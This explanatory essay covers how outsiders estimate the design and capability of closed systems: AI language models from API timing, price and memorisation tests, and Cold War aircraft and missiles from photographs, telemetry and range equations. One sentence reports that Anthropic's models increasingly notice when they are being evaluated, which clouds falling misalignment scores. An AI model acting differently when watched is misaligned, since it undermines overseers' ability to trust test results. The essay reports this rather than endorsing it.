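# Estimating what a closed system is and can do from its outward form and its test results

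## Closed systems, and what an outsider can learn about them

Companies rarely disclose how large the most widely used AI language models are. In *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimated size from a model's answers and the delay before the first word of each. They tested the method on 32 models whose size is public. For models with more than three billion parameters (the numbers a neural network learns in training), the estimates were within 53% of the true count.

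A closed system, or black box, is one the analyst cannot look inside. The analyst can observe only its outward form, its inputs and outputs, and any side effects of running it. A rival's aircraft is closed to a foreign air force, and a commercial AI model is closed to its customers, though its maker can look inside at any time. In a fully open system, nothing that matters to its construction is hidden. *Accountability and Forensics in the Era of Closed Language Models* (Finlayson, 2026), a lecture at the University of Southern California, puts OLMo and Pythia in that class because their developers released the parameters, the training data and the training code. Llama and Mistral are "open-weight": anyone can download the parameters (also called weights), but the data and the training process stay private. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini are closed, and users can only send text and receive text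 back.

Almost everyone who studies a closed system already knows something relevant to it. An aircraft analyst knows what fuel weighs and how jet engines behave, and someone assessing a closed language model knows from open models how engineers usually build them. A grey-box estimate combines this assumed knowledge with outside observation. The assumptions can be wrong without warning, because a maker who has departed from usual practice will not announce it.

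The analyst wants a working model, which is a description or simulation that predicts what the system will do in cases nobody has observed yet. The model can be very simple. Principia Cybernetica Web, an online reference on systems theory, gives the example of a city's pollution. An analyst can estimate the carbon dioxide leaving the city from the total fuel entering it, without tracing each delivery to a particular chimney.

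### The sealed box

The black box began as a practical problem for electrical engineers. An engineer is given a sealed box with terminals, may apply any voltage to the input and watch the output, and has to deduce what he can about the contents. Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, mentions a real case in which a secret, sealed bomb-sight had gone wrong and someone had to decide, without opening it, whether to send it for repair or scrap it.

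Ashby, a British psychiatrist, developed a general method for the problem. The experimenter first decides which inputs to vary and which outputs to watch, then keeps a dated record of both. In one of Ashby's examples, a box fallen from a flying saucer hums at one pitch until the experimenter pushes a switch and the pitch doubles. If the same state and input always lead to the same next state, the experimenter can use the record to make a table of the box's behaviour. If they do not, he either looks for a variable he has missed or settles for predicting averages. The record already contains everything he can learn from those inputs and outputs, and analysis only rearranges it. Some states also occur only once, as in Ashby's example of an enemy mine that explodes under investigation.

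He argued that random prodding is as defensible as any other plan when the box is wholly unknown. A better plan requires experience with boxes of the same class, and the grey-box estimate relies on such experience too.

In *A General Black Box Theory*, Bunge (1963) later gave the idea a mathematical form that covers physical, biological and social systems. He called his theory "superficial" because it ignores the structure of the box, and he built it partly to show the limits of such an approach.

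One of those limits concerns identifiability, which is whether the available observations could, even in principle, single out one design. Take a lamp that lights only when two switches, X and Y, are both on. One builder wires the switches in series. A second builder runs the current through X and then into a fork, where one branch conducts when X is off and the other when Y is on. The first branch is useless because no current reaches the fork while X is off, so the lamp lights on exactly the same occasions. In the algebra of switches, X(not-X + Y) = XY. A person who can only flip the switches and watch the lamp could try all four combinations and still not know which of the two circuits it is. Ashby credits the mathematician Claude Shannon with the general result that an indefinitely large number of networks can produce any given behaviour.

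Two devices can be indistinguishable from outside even if they use different technologies. In another of Ashby's examples, an axle drives a heavy wheel through a spring while the wheel drags in a trough of liquid. The second device is an electrical circuit with a coil, a resistor and a capacitor. When their values are matched, any sequence of inputs produces the same sequence of readings on both output dials, so an observer who cannot see the middle of either machine cannot tell them apart by any number of tests.

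The two boxes can't be told apart by their dials alone, but someone allowed to weigh them could probably do it quickly. Whether a machine can be identified depends on which observations the analyst can make and which candidates he is willing to rule out beforehand. An analyst who only wants to predict the dial doesn't need to identify the machine.

### Terms for AI models

A language model is a neural network that produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Its size is its number of parameters. Many current models use only part of the network for each token, so analysts distinguish total parameters from active parameters, the ones used for a given token. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). For the largest models it is on the order of 10²⁶ FLOP.

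In pretraining, the first stage of training, the network learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Later stages teach it skills such as writing code, solving science problems and acting as an assistant. Much of this later training is reinforcement learning, in which the model's attempts at a task earn rewards. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text after the first stage, so lower is better. It is usually the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is this average with the logarithm undone, so a model that always gave the right token a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, treats the methods that come after pretraining mostly as ways of harnessing the intelligence that pretraining produces.

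Outsiders reach a closed model through an API, an interface that accepts text and returns the model's answer. They measure it with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A capability index combines many benchmark scores into one scale. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), maintained by the research group Epoch AI. Elicitation means getting the best performance out of a model through prompts, tools, retries or further training. An internal model is one that its developer runs but has not released, so outsiders cannot query it through an API.

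### Design, capability and behaviour

People who ask what a closed system is may be asking about its design, its capability or its behaviour. The design is what the system consists of, such as an aircraft's engines and fuel tanks or a model's parameters, data and training. The capability is the most it can do. The behaviour is what it will do next in the conditions it actually meets.

Even inside information on one of these can mislead about another. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, recently set the pretraining loss of several OpenAI models beside their scores on his company's in-house version of the ECI, and IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, gives the figures:

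| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three have nearly the same pretraining loss but are 22 points apart in capability, because reinforcement learning can raise capability without changing the loss. An analyst who had obtained only the loss figures would have ranked GPT-4.5 first, but it came third in capability.

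Inferring a system's design from its capability is no more reliable. Developers keep getting more out of each parameter. According to *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), a paper on estimating model size, a model with 7 billion parameters from 2026 matches one with 70 billion from 2023 on reasoning tasks. Estimating the newer model's size by comparing its reasoning score with those of 2023 models would therefore give a figure ten times too large.

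A model's behaviour also depends on the settings of the service that runs it. Finlayson describes repeatedly asking a model for a random letter of the alphabet and only ever getting a, c, f, k or z, probably because the service restricts each choice to the five most probable tokens. Without that restriction, the same parameters would produce other letters, so an outsider could not have predicted the five from the network's design or its best performance. Kaplan raised a further difficulty with behavioural tests when discussing Anthropic's own results. Automated misalignment scores have fallen as Anthropic's models have grown, but the models have also become more aware of being evaluated, which makes the fall harder to interpret.

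### Where the evidence comes from

Outward form is the oldest source of evidence about a closed system. The Cold War argument over the range of the Soviet Backfire bomber relied heavily on photographs. A language model has almost no outward form, unless one counts the data centre where it runs.

Sometimes somebody else runs the tests and the analyst only observes, as with a rival's trial flights or the benchmark scores in a developer's announcement. The analyst does not choose the conditions and may not learn what they were. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that none of the 13 companies it scored adequately disclosed how much their training data overlapped with their test questions. A high score might therefore come partly from memorized answers.

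An analyst who can supply a model's inputs can learn more about it. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (2026) describes one method, in which the researcher feeds a model fragments of texts that almost every training collection contains, such as classical literature and scripture, and counts how often it predicts the next word correctly. The number of parameters limits how much a model can memorise, so good recall implies at least a certain size. The method gives no upper limit, because a large model may have memorised less than it could.

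Side effects are the by-products of running a system. For a commercial model, they include price, speed and the electricity its data centre uses. A larger model costs more to run and, on the same hardware, usually answers more slowly, and Epoch AI has estimated parameter counts on that basis. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* puts the acknowledged uncertainty of such estimates at a factor of two or more. They are imprecise partly because price also includes a profit margin and speed also depends on the chips.

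Disclosures are the remaining source of information, and an analyst has to check them like any other. In September 2024, the developer of Reflection 70B announced it as the best open-source model in the world. Three days later, in a post that Finlayson reproduces, a user alleged that the model's API was passing requests to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and deleting the word "claude" from the replies.

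### What developers publish and what they keep back

Closed developers usually publish test results but withhold details of how they built their models. Wan and colleagues scored companies on 100 indicators of transparency and found them most secretive about training data, training compute, how customers use the models and the effects of that use. Companies commonly reported evaluations of capability and risk, but often without enough detail for an outsider to repeat them. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) lists Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI as scoring zero on basic facts such as model size, components and architecture.

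The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to just under 41 in 2025. Part of that drop may come from changes to the index's indicators, several of which became stricter. But some companies did disclose less, or later. AI21 Labs gave its training compute in 2024 (6 × 10²³ FLOP) but left it out a year later. Meta issued no technical report for Llama 4, as Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* notes, and Google's report on Gemini 2.5 came late.

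In late 2026 two leading developers became more open about one thing, their pretraining losses. Pachocki released OpenAI's on November 22, conceding that they would give competitors a clearer view of the company's position. The data cover 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, all measured on one fixed set of text from OpenAI's own codebase (Cotra and Denain 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). Outsiders can use them to compare OpenAI's models with each other, but not with another company's models unless that company measures loss on the same text. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded on December 4 by publishing Anthropic's loss curve, and remarked that laboratories rarely share such data.

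Anthropic's charts included three models that no outsider can use, from August, September and November 2026. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the November model scores well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, says in the same report that outsiders tend to overestimate the company's training compute. Most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP each to train, some far less.

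That corrects outside estimates, but only loosely, because it sets an upper limit for "most" models without naming them. In the comments on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, one reader pointed out that the wording doesn't rule out the largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more.

An evaluator with inside access may not be able to share the evidence it sees with everyone else. In autumn 2026, the evaluation group METR examined internal evidence at Anthropic, with a degree of access few evaluators get. METR could state its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

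### The order of work

An analyst outside the company first chooses a specific quantity to estimate, such as the model's total number of parameters, because the estimate can then be checked if the true figure is ever published. "How good is this model?" is too vague to check in this way. The analyst then gathers evidence about the quantity, preferably of more than one kind, since an estimate based on price and one based on a memory test are unlikely to be wrong in the same way.

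Before applying a method to the unknown system, the analyst fits it on a reference set of similar systems whose designs are public. Ellis and colleagues used the 32 open models for a test of this kind. Errors on the reference set indicate how large the error on the closed system is likely to be, but only if the closed system resembles the open ones, which is often uncertain. These errors are conveniently expressed as fold error, the factor by which an estimate misses the true value. A fold error of 2× means the estimate is twice or half the true value.

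The analyst makes the estimate only after these steps, and gives a range around it. The analyst then checks it against evidence not used to make it, and later against the truth if the developer discloses it. The estimate also needs a date, because a developer can change what a service returns without changing its name. This is called drift, and it means that an estimate that was right in spring may describe a model that customers can no longer reach in autumn.

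## Working out a weapon's performance from photographs and observed flights

Whenever the Soviet Union showed a new aircraft in public, the US Air Force wanted to know how fast, how high and how far it could fly. *Estimating Aircraft Performance*, an article by Isadore Herman in the CIA's internal journal from the early 1960s, described how a team could work this out from a few photographs taken from the ground. Specialists at the Air Force's Foreign Technology Division got the shape from the photographs and filled in most of the rest from what they knew of American aircraft.

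### From photographs to a simulated mission

The team first works out the aircraft's true proportions, because a photograph taken at an angle shortens some dimensions more than others. Herman illustrates the method with a rectangular block. The analyst knows that the block's sides meet at right angles, and can calculate which proportions would fit the image for each possible camera angle. The many possibilities from one photograph form a line on a graph, and a second photograph from another angle gives another line. Both photographs show the same block, so its true proportions lie where the lines cross.

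A similar method works for aeroplanes because their shape is regular. The line between the wingtips is perpendicular to the centre line of the fuselage, the two tips are equally far from that centre line, and the tail fin stands upright. The specialist uses the apparent length, span and tail height to find the true ratios between them. He can then work backwards from those ratios to find the aircraft's roll, pitch and yaw in any one picture. A photo interpreter corrects the image and draws the aircraft from three sides. If no photograph shows a part, he has to make an informed guess, with help from people who know aircraft components.

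The drawing now shows the aircraft's shape but not its size. If the analyst knows how far away the aircraft was, the scale is the camera's focal length divided by that distance. For example, a 300 mm lens at 600 metres gives a scale of 1 to 2,000, so a 30-metre wing covers 15 mm of film. The distance to an aircraft in flight is usually unknown, so analysts look for a familiar object in the picture, or for a part they recognise from earlier models, such as a gun turret or radar dome, and assume its size has not changed. An error in the scale grows in later calculations. If the drawing is 10% too large in every dimension, the wing area comes out 21% too large and the volume available for fuel 33% too large.

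Outside observers can see only the engine's intake and exhaust. Propulsion specialists measure both and look for a known engine that fits. Usually they find none, and have to work through several possible designs to get a first curve of thrust against speed. The openings alone don't identify the engine, because a wide tailpipe could belong to a powerful engine that burns a lot of fuel or to a bypass engine with much less thrust and lower fuel consumption.

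Analysts estimate an aircraft's weight with formulas. The formula for a wing, for example, takes into account its dimensions, material and structure, the speeds it has to withstand and the weight of the whole aircraft. Engineers fit the formula to aircraft whose weights they know, and it differs between makers such as Boeing and Douglas. Herman wanted a formula for Soviet aircraft and eventually one for each Soviet design bureau. "In this we still have a long way to go," he admitted. The gap was serious because, if two American companies built differently enough to need separate formulas, there was little reason to expect either formula to fit a Soviet bureau's aircraft.

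A structures specialist then works out the internal framework from clues such as lines of rivets, and a layout specialist fits the engines, equipment and fuel inside the drawn outline. All the fuel the weight analyst assumed must fit, and the aircraft must still balance.

Aerodynamics specialists estimate drag, the resistance of the air, by adding up several kinds. Skin friction grows with the area exposed to the airstream. Near the speed of sound, the air in front of the aircraft compresses and total drag rises sharply. Parts that sit close together disturb each other's airflow, so an aircraft with external fuel tanks has more drag than the sum of the aircraft's and the tanks' separate drag. Producing lift also adds drag. Supersonic flight adds more, because the point where the lift acts moves from a quarter of the way back along the wing to about halfway, and the pilot has to trim the aircraft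 to compensate. The division compared the drag formulas of several aircraft companies and adopted the one that agreed best with wind-tunnel and flight tests. To estimate lift, it needed the exact cross-section of the wing, which photographs seldom show, so analysts picked a typical section of about the right thickness and used NASA's measurements of similar ones.

Next the team compares the thrust the aircraft needs at each speed with the thrust its supposed engine can produce. If the two don't match, the team has to recheck its estimate of either the engine or the aerodynamics. Project monitors decide between them using all the intelligence they have, including what they believe the Soviet air force wanted from the aircraft. That is reasonable when the physical evidence runs out, but it makes the performance estimates depend partly on a belief about the aircraft's purpose. Someone who later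 cites a long estimated range as proof that the aircraft is an intercontinental bomber may therefore be arguing in a circle.

Finally, analysts calculate how the aircraft would perform during take-off, climb, cruise, combat and the journey home. For each altitude, they calculate the rate of climb at a series of speeds. In steady flight, it is (thrust − drag) × speed ÷ weight. The top of the resulting curve marks the best speed for climbing, and the point where the curve falls to zero marks the maximum speed at that altitude. Analysts must repeat the calculations as the aircraft burns fuel and gets lighter.

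Some inputs to a range estimate are conventions, such as how much fuel to hold in reserve for landing. American military rules called for enough for 30 minutes' flying plus 5% of the initial fuel. Herman's team thought this excessive for a bomber and dropped the 5%, which lengthened the estimated range. For the Bison, a Soviet heavy bomber, they also assumed that the pilot would fly those last 30 minutes on two engines to save fuel. Two analysts with identical photographs could therefore publish different ranges because they assumed different reserves.

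Estimating one aircraft's performance used to take more than 250 engineer-hours. By the time Herman wrote, a computer could do about 180 hours of that work in under an hour, leaving engineers 70 or 80 hours of work. He calls the estimates reliable but gives no example of one checked against an aircraft of known performance.

### How far could the Backfire fly?

In August 1969 an American reconnaissance satellite photographed a new swing-wing bomber at a factory in Kazan. Its Soviet designation was Tu-22M, and NATO named it Backfire. According to The Space Review's *The Backfire bomber controversy*, satellite pictures by the mid-1970s could show details less than 30 centimetres across. Interpreters measured the fuselage and compared the aircraft with Tu-95 bombers of known size at the same airfields. They also had a 15-pound model of the production version, which the National Photographic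 Interpretation Center's *Three-Dimensional Model Announcement* describes. They estimated the bomber's fuel capacity from its internal volume, then used that figure to estimate its range.

The Backfire bomber's estimated range mattered for arms control because the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating limits on strategic weapons. If the Backfire could reach the United States without refuelling, the Americans had good reason to count it as a strategic weapon. Several agencies and contractors had largely agreed that its range was long until the CIA produced a much lower figure in the mid-1970s.

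Some of the competing figures come from *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976) by Team B, a panel of outside experts whom the CIA's director had allowed to reassess the agency's secret evidence on Soviet forces. The table compares the estimates of unrefuelled range with the figure that became known after the Cold War, about 3,700 nautical miles.

| Who gave the figure | Range (nautical miles) | Fold error |
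|---|---|---|
| US Air Force, 1976 | 5,400 | 1.46× too high |
| Majority of US agencies, according to Team B | about 5,200 | 1.41× too high |
| CIA and State Department, 1976 | 3,525 to 4,150 | from 1.05× too low to 1.12× too high |
| General Trusov, Soviet arms negotiator | 5,000 | 1.35× too high |
| Leonid Brezhnev, to President Ford | about 3,200 | 1.16× too low |

Brezhnev had said only that the Backfire had half the range of the Bison, so his figure depends on what the Americans believed about the Bison. His own negotiator gave a much higher number. Even the "true" range is less certain than the table suggests, because range varies with payload, altitude and speed. *The Bomber That Won by Being Good Enough*, an article on MiGFlug's commercial website, says Tupolev claimed a combat radius of only 2,200 km (about 1,190 nautical miles) for early aircraft, but doesn't specify the mission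 conditions.

North American Rockwell, General Dynamics, Britain's Royal Air Force and the US Air Force's Foreign Technology Division had all produced high estimates. Major General George Keegan, the head of Air Force intelligence, asked why only the CIA's estimate was so low. According to declassified files found by The Space Review, the CIA replied that the earlier studies shared three assumptions: that fuel filled most of the available space, that the bomber had an uprated version of an engine from a supersonic airliner, and that its aerodynamics were the best possible at take-off and in the cruise. Nobody had confirmed any of these assumptions, so four matching estimates were only slightly better evidence than one.

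The CIA also had new evidence, not all of which appears in the declassified papers. According to Team B's report, the agency had analysed twelve Backfire missions and inferred an aircraft of about 236,000 pounds (107 tonnes) with a radius of 1,850 to 2,100 nautical miles. The radius was about right, but the weight may have been too low, because reference works commonly give a maximum take-off weight of 122 tonnes for the Tu-22M2, the first version built in quantity. A range estimate can be right despite an error in weight if other errors happen to offset it.

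Keegan disputed the reanalysis point by point. For instance, he argued that the newer model's larger wing would give it more range, and the CIA responded by citing an unpublished NASA study which found that the wing's extra drag cancelled the benefit. A Navy intelligence officer explained in an internal memo in August 1976 that the starting assumptions behind the disputed estimates largely determined the result. Team B agreed that different assumptions could substantially lower the high estimates or raise the low ones.

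### Sweetman's calculator

Early in 1977, the American magazine *Aviation Week* published a grainy photograph of a Backfire in flight. Bill Sweetman and Doug Richardson, who wrote for its British rival *Flight International*, enlarged and traced it on a device that the magazine's artists used to turn photographs into drawings. The aircraft's basic dimensions were already public. They used a grid of lines parallel to the wingtips and fuselage to construct a plan and a side view, and estimated how much space there was for fuel.

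Then they worked out where the Backfire could carry its fuel. The thin outer wings could hold little. The tanks could not extend all the way forward to the cockpit, because almost all the fuel would then sit ahead of the aircraft's centre of gravity, and the balance would shift too far as the engines burned it. They estimated the fuel load at 50 tonnes. Britain's Ministry of Defence told a colleague that Sweetman was badly wrong. In 1992 Sweetman saw a fact sheet from Tupolev, the Backfire's designers, that gave the fuel load as 54 tonnes.

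Another public estimate shows how much it mattered where analysts assumed the fuel tanks were. Heritage Foundation's *The Soviet Backfire Bomber* (1978) reproduces figures that Georg Panyalev published in 1975, before the photograph appeared. He put the take-off weight at 130 tonnes, only 7% above the usual published figure for the Tu-22M2, but the fuel at 68 tonnes, 26% too high.

A simple version of the range equation shows what such differences do. At any moment in the cruise, the distance an aircraft covers per tonne of fuel is roughly *k/W*, where *W* is its weight and *k* combines speed, engine efficiency and aerodynamics. Adding up these distances as the weight falls from *W₀* at the start to *W₁* at the end gives

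*R* = *k* ln(*W₀/W₁*)

This illustration ignores take-off, climb and reserves. An aircraft that takes off at 122 tonnes and burns 54 tonnes of fuel finishes at 68 tonnes. If its range is 3,700 nautical miles, *k* must be about 6,330. With Sweetman's 50 tonnes of fuel, the same *k* gives a range of about 3,340 nautical miles, so a 7% error in the fuel produces a 10% error in the range.

To reach the Air Force's 5,400 miles, the same aircraft would need about 70 tonnes of fuel. That would leave 52 tonnes for everything else, which is the empty weight Panyalev gave for the Backfire, so it could carry no bombs or crew. Panyalev's heavier version, with 130 tonnes at take-off and 68 of fuel, would fly about 4,690 miles. To reach 5,400, it would need a *k* about 15% higher, from a better engine or lower drag. The high estimates needed generous assumptions about both how much fuel the bomber carried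 and how efficiently it used it.

### Pressure on the analysts

Soon after Sweetman published his figures, an engineer at the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas telephoned to ask how he had reached the same numbers as the engineer's own team, which had been working for the CIA. The engineer said that Keegan had threatened to interfere with the company's contract for the F-15 fighter unless the team changed its result, and that the chief executive, Sanford McDonnell, refused. This is Sweetman's recollection of what an unnamed engineer told him, so it is plausible evidence of pressure but not proof.

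Others suspected the CIA of slanting its estimate the opposite way to make an arms agreement easier. *Reckless Concession* (August 1976), a newspaper column, complained that some in Washington were ready to accept the Soviet claim that the Backfire was not a heavy bomber. *Aviation Week* alleged manipulation. In *Letter to the Honorable Howard H. Baker, Jr. from George Bush* (1976) and the attached correspondence, Bush, then the CIA's director, denied ever receiving a suggestion to slant intelligence and said he thought his analysts would resign before doing so. He was hardly a neutral witness, but an internal CIA chronology recorded that other intelligence bodies had known of the new analysis since April 1975, well before the dispute became public, and the lower figure proved right.

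The negotiators finally agreed not to count the Backfire as an intercontinental bomber, provided the Soviet Union did not equip it for refuelling in the air. The bomber's range was still a concern in January 1979, when the CIA's director, Stansfield Turner, was asking his staff about new configurations that might let it fly farther, according to a short CIA memo, *Backfire* (1979).

### Worst cases and familiar designs

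Team B made no range estimate of its own, but it forecast how many Backfires the Soviet Union would build. It expected perhaps 500 by early 1984. The actual number was 235. When the panel wrote in December 1976, the force had a little over 20 aircraft at two bases. To reach 500 in about seven years, the factory would have needed to build nearly 70 a year. Photo interpreters later counted 30.5 for the year to July 1983, and peak production was about 30 a year.

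The panel saw in photographs that the factory was growing, and took this as a sign that production might go even faster. The CIA, answering a similar argument from Keegan, pointed out that 20% more floor space need not mean more bombers, because the factory could use the space to service finished ones.

Bush's agency had picked Team B's members partly because they took a darker view of Soviet intentions than most analysts. Leaning that way was defensible. Raymond Garthoff, in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, describes how analysts often hedged towards the worst plausible case, reasoning that an underestimate could bring defeat while an overestimate would only waste money. He objects that the threat was not fixed, because what the Americans built in response to their estimates could influence what the Soviet Union built next.

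The estimates were sometimes far too high. In the mid-1950s, American estimates projected 700 to 800 Soviet heavy bombers, but the Soviet Union never fielded more than 150, plus about 50 configured as tankers. In December 1957, a national estimate allowed for up to 500 Soviet intercontinental missiles by mid-1961, but the Soviet Union had only four that year.

Trimming every estimate to correct for overestimation would also have failed, because by the mid-1960s the same agencies were underestimating. In 1964 they expected the Soviet Union to have 400 to 700 intercontinental missiles by mid-1970, and it had 1,371. They had assumed that Soviet leaders would want only enough missiles for deterrence, even though the United States was already building more than a thousand for the same stated purpose.

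A related mistake is to assume that the other side builds weapons as one's own side does, which is a form of what intelligence analysts call mirror-imaging. Team B accused the CIA of mirror-imaging for supposing that Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war as Americans did. The Air Force seems to have made the engineering version of the mistake in its Backfire estimate. The Space Review cites Robert Clark, the author of a textbook on intelligence analysis, who wrote that an American bomber of the Backfire's size and shape could easily have had intercontinental range. Soviet bombers, however, used fuel less efficiently.

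### What the MiG-25 was made of

Western analysts made a similar mistake with the MiG-25, a Soviet fighter first shown publicly in 1967. It had huge air intakes, two tail fins and a large wing, and Soviet pilots set speed and altitude records in it. Many in the West concluded that it was both extremely fast and highly manoeuvrable. Concern about it influenced the design of the American F-15.

On 6 September 1976 a Soviet pilot, Viktor Belenko, defected by flying a MiG-25 to Hakodate in northern Japan. American and Japanese specialists took it apart before returning it. They found an airframe made mostly of steel, which is about 1.7 times as dense as titanium, the metal an American designer would probably have chosen for such speeds. The MiG-25 weighed roughly 36 tonnes fully loaded, against about 20 for an early F-15, and its wing was only slightly larger. It needed that wing to keep such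 a heavy aircraft in the air. Analysts working from a photograph had assumed the aircraft was lighter, so they had taken the large wing as a sign of manoeuvrability.

Herman had acknowledged this weakness in his weight formulas, which used material as one of their inputs. A photograph of a painted aircraft does not show the material under the paint.

Watching the aircraft fly had not exposed the mistake either. Israeli radar had tracked a MiG-25 over the Sinai at more than three times the speed of sound. According to John Barron's *MiG Pilot* (1980), Belenko told his interrogators that the flight had ruined the engines. He said the aircraft could not safely exceed 2.8 times the speed of sound and that its pilots had orders to stay below 2.5. He put the combat radius at no more than about 300 km. The radar track had been accurate, but it recorded a speed the aircraft could reach only once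 on a set of engines.

In *CIA's Analysis of Soviet Science and Technology*, Clarence Smith lists the range and jamming resistance of the MiG-25's radar among the questions that occupied analysts. The specialists in Japan found that the radar used vacuum tubes, which looked primitive by American standards, but was powerful enough to overcome a good deal of jamming. Judging its performance from the age of its components would have been a mistake.

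### Listening to a test

During a test flight, an aircraft or missile radios sensor readings, called telemetry, to the ground so that its designers can find out what went wrong if it fails. A foreign intelligence service with a receiver in the right place can record them too. The designers know which sensor produces each trace, but American analysts, Smith explains, faced hundreds of unlabelled traces and had to work out what each one measured. They then built a computer model of the missile and adjusted it until it reproduced the observed flights as closely as possible.

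Good recordings were scarce. In a 1969 CIA study, only 1% of intercepted signals concerned the performance and characteristics of Soviet missiles, while 94% helped to locate and count radars and other emitters. Analysts could also disagree about what the recordings meant, as they did with the SS-8 missile.

The Soviet Union began testing the SS-8 in April 1961. The Defense Department suspected that the missile was very large, because the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, had spoken of one that could carry very large bombs and the SS-8 was the only candidate. Analysts spent two years studying its telemetry, its trajectory and optical recordings of its reentry. In early 1963 the official estimate still allowed for either a small missile with a warhead of about 3,500 pounds or a large one with a warhead of about 17,500 pounds.

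Analysts can disagree fivefold over the same data because a rocket's acceleration depends on its thrust divided by its mass. A missile with five times the thrust and five times the mass of another can follow the same path, so an analyst cannot determine from the path alone which missile flew.

Two panels of outside scientists reviewed the evidence in 1963. The first concluded that the missile was probably smaller than the Air Force believed, and that its payload might be only 4,000 to 5,000 pounds. The second agreed that it was small. The Air Force and the Defense Intelligence Agency did not accept this until November 1964, when the Soviet army paraded a new missile through Moscow. Its size and shape showed that it could only be the SS-8, and that its reentry vehicle could weigh only 3,000 to 4,000 pounds, close to the first panel's estimate.

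### The Hwasong-14

A missile's range is easier to estimate than its size. On 4 July 2017 North Korea fired a Hwasong-14 missile almost straight up. State media reported that it reached a peak height, or apogee, of 2,802 km and came down in the sea 933 km away after 39 minutes. Outsiders wanted to know how far the same missile would go on a flatter path.

The apogee gives the speed. If a missile coasts up to a height *h* above an Earth of radius *R*, it must have set out with a speed *v* given by

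*v*² = 2*gRh*/(*R* + *h*)

where *g* is the acceleration of gravity at the surface. With *R* = 6,371 km, *v* comes to about 6.2 km per second. The next step compares this with the speed of a satellite skimming the Earth's surface, by defining ν = *v*²/(*gR*). A value of 1 would mean orbit, and the Hwasong-14 had about 0.61. The greatest distance it could cover, expressed as an angle φ at the centre of the Earth, then follows from

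sin(φ/2) = ν/(2 − ν)

For a vertical shot, the two formulas combine into sin(φ/2) = *h/R*, so anyone with a pocket calculator can roughly estimate a missile's range from its reported apogee. Here the right-hand side is 0.44, so φ is about 52 degrees, or about 5,800 km along the ground, which is above the usual 5,500 km threshold for an intercontinental missile.

All of this depends on the apogee, and Russia's defence ministry reported a much lower one, 535 km, which would imply a range of only about 1,070 km. The flight time supports the higher figure of 2,802 km. A missile that peaks at 535 km comes down after 11 or 12 minutes of coasting, but the US military tracked this one for 37 minutes. Coasting up to 2,802 km and back takes about 34 minutes, and the slow climb at the start of a real launch accounts for the few extra minutes.

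David Wright, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, published an estimated range of about 6,700 km within hours of the test, enough to reach all of Alaska. His figure is higher than the simple formula's 5,800 km mainly because the formula assumes the missile leaves the ground at full speed. A real rocket accelerates for several minutes. When it climbs almost vertically, gravity works directly against the engines that whole time. On a flatter path, gravity takes away less speed, so the missile ends up faster. It has also covered some distance and gained some height before it starts to coast. In the simple formula, raising the speed by 0.28 km per second, less than 5%, would be enough to increase the range from 5,800 km to 6,700 km. The Earth's rotation adds a little more range if the missile flies east.

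These corrections don't account for the payload. State media did not say how much the missile carried, and a lighter load makes a rocket faster. Suppose, with invented figures, that its last stage burns 3 tonnes of propellant, weighs half a tonne when empty and expels its exhaust at 2.8 km per second. The speed it gains is the exhaust speed multiplied by the natural logarithm of the ratio of its mass before the burn to its mass after. The stage would add about 4.4 km per second with a 300 kg payload and about 3.7 with 600 kg. If the missile carried 300 kg on 4 July, a 600 kg payload would cut the simple range from 5,800 km to about 4,100 km.

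The payload became more important after a second test on 28 July, in which the missile rose to about 3,700 km. Wright calculated a range of 10,400 km, far enough to threaten much of the continental United States. He warned that a real warhead might weigh more than whatever the missile had carried, which would shorten the range, but many headlines omitted this.

Theodore Postol, an MIT physicist, and the German missile engineers Markus Schiller and Robert Schmucker took the warning much further. In an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that August, they reconstructed the rocket from photographs and their knowledge of the Soviet engines it appeared to use. They concluded that North Korea had flown it with a reduced payload, and that it could not deliver a first-generation atomic bomb to the lower 48 states. They and Wright largely accepted the same trajectories. They disagreed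 with the alarming headlines about how far the missile could fly with a heavier payload than anyone had seen it carry.

Photographs can narrow this gap because the size of the tanks limits how much propellant the rocket holds, but closing it requires assumptions about the engines and about how light North Korean engineers can make an empty stage. A warhead must also survive the return through the atmosphere. Michael Elleman, a missile specialist at the International Institute for Strategic Studies, studied video of the July 28 test from a camera in northern Japan and thought that the re-entry vehicle had probably broken up before it reached the sea. In November 2018, he reexamined the missile's range using new flight data and concluded on the website *38 North* that it was shorter than many analysts had thought.

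## Learning how a closed system works by feeding it inputs

The analysts who studied the MiG-25 and the SS-8 could only record what Soviet crews chose to do. Someone who holds a sealed device, or has an account with the company that runs it, can choose the inputs. In his 1956 paper "Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines", the American mathematician Edward Moore worked out how much an experimenter can learn about a machine by doing this.

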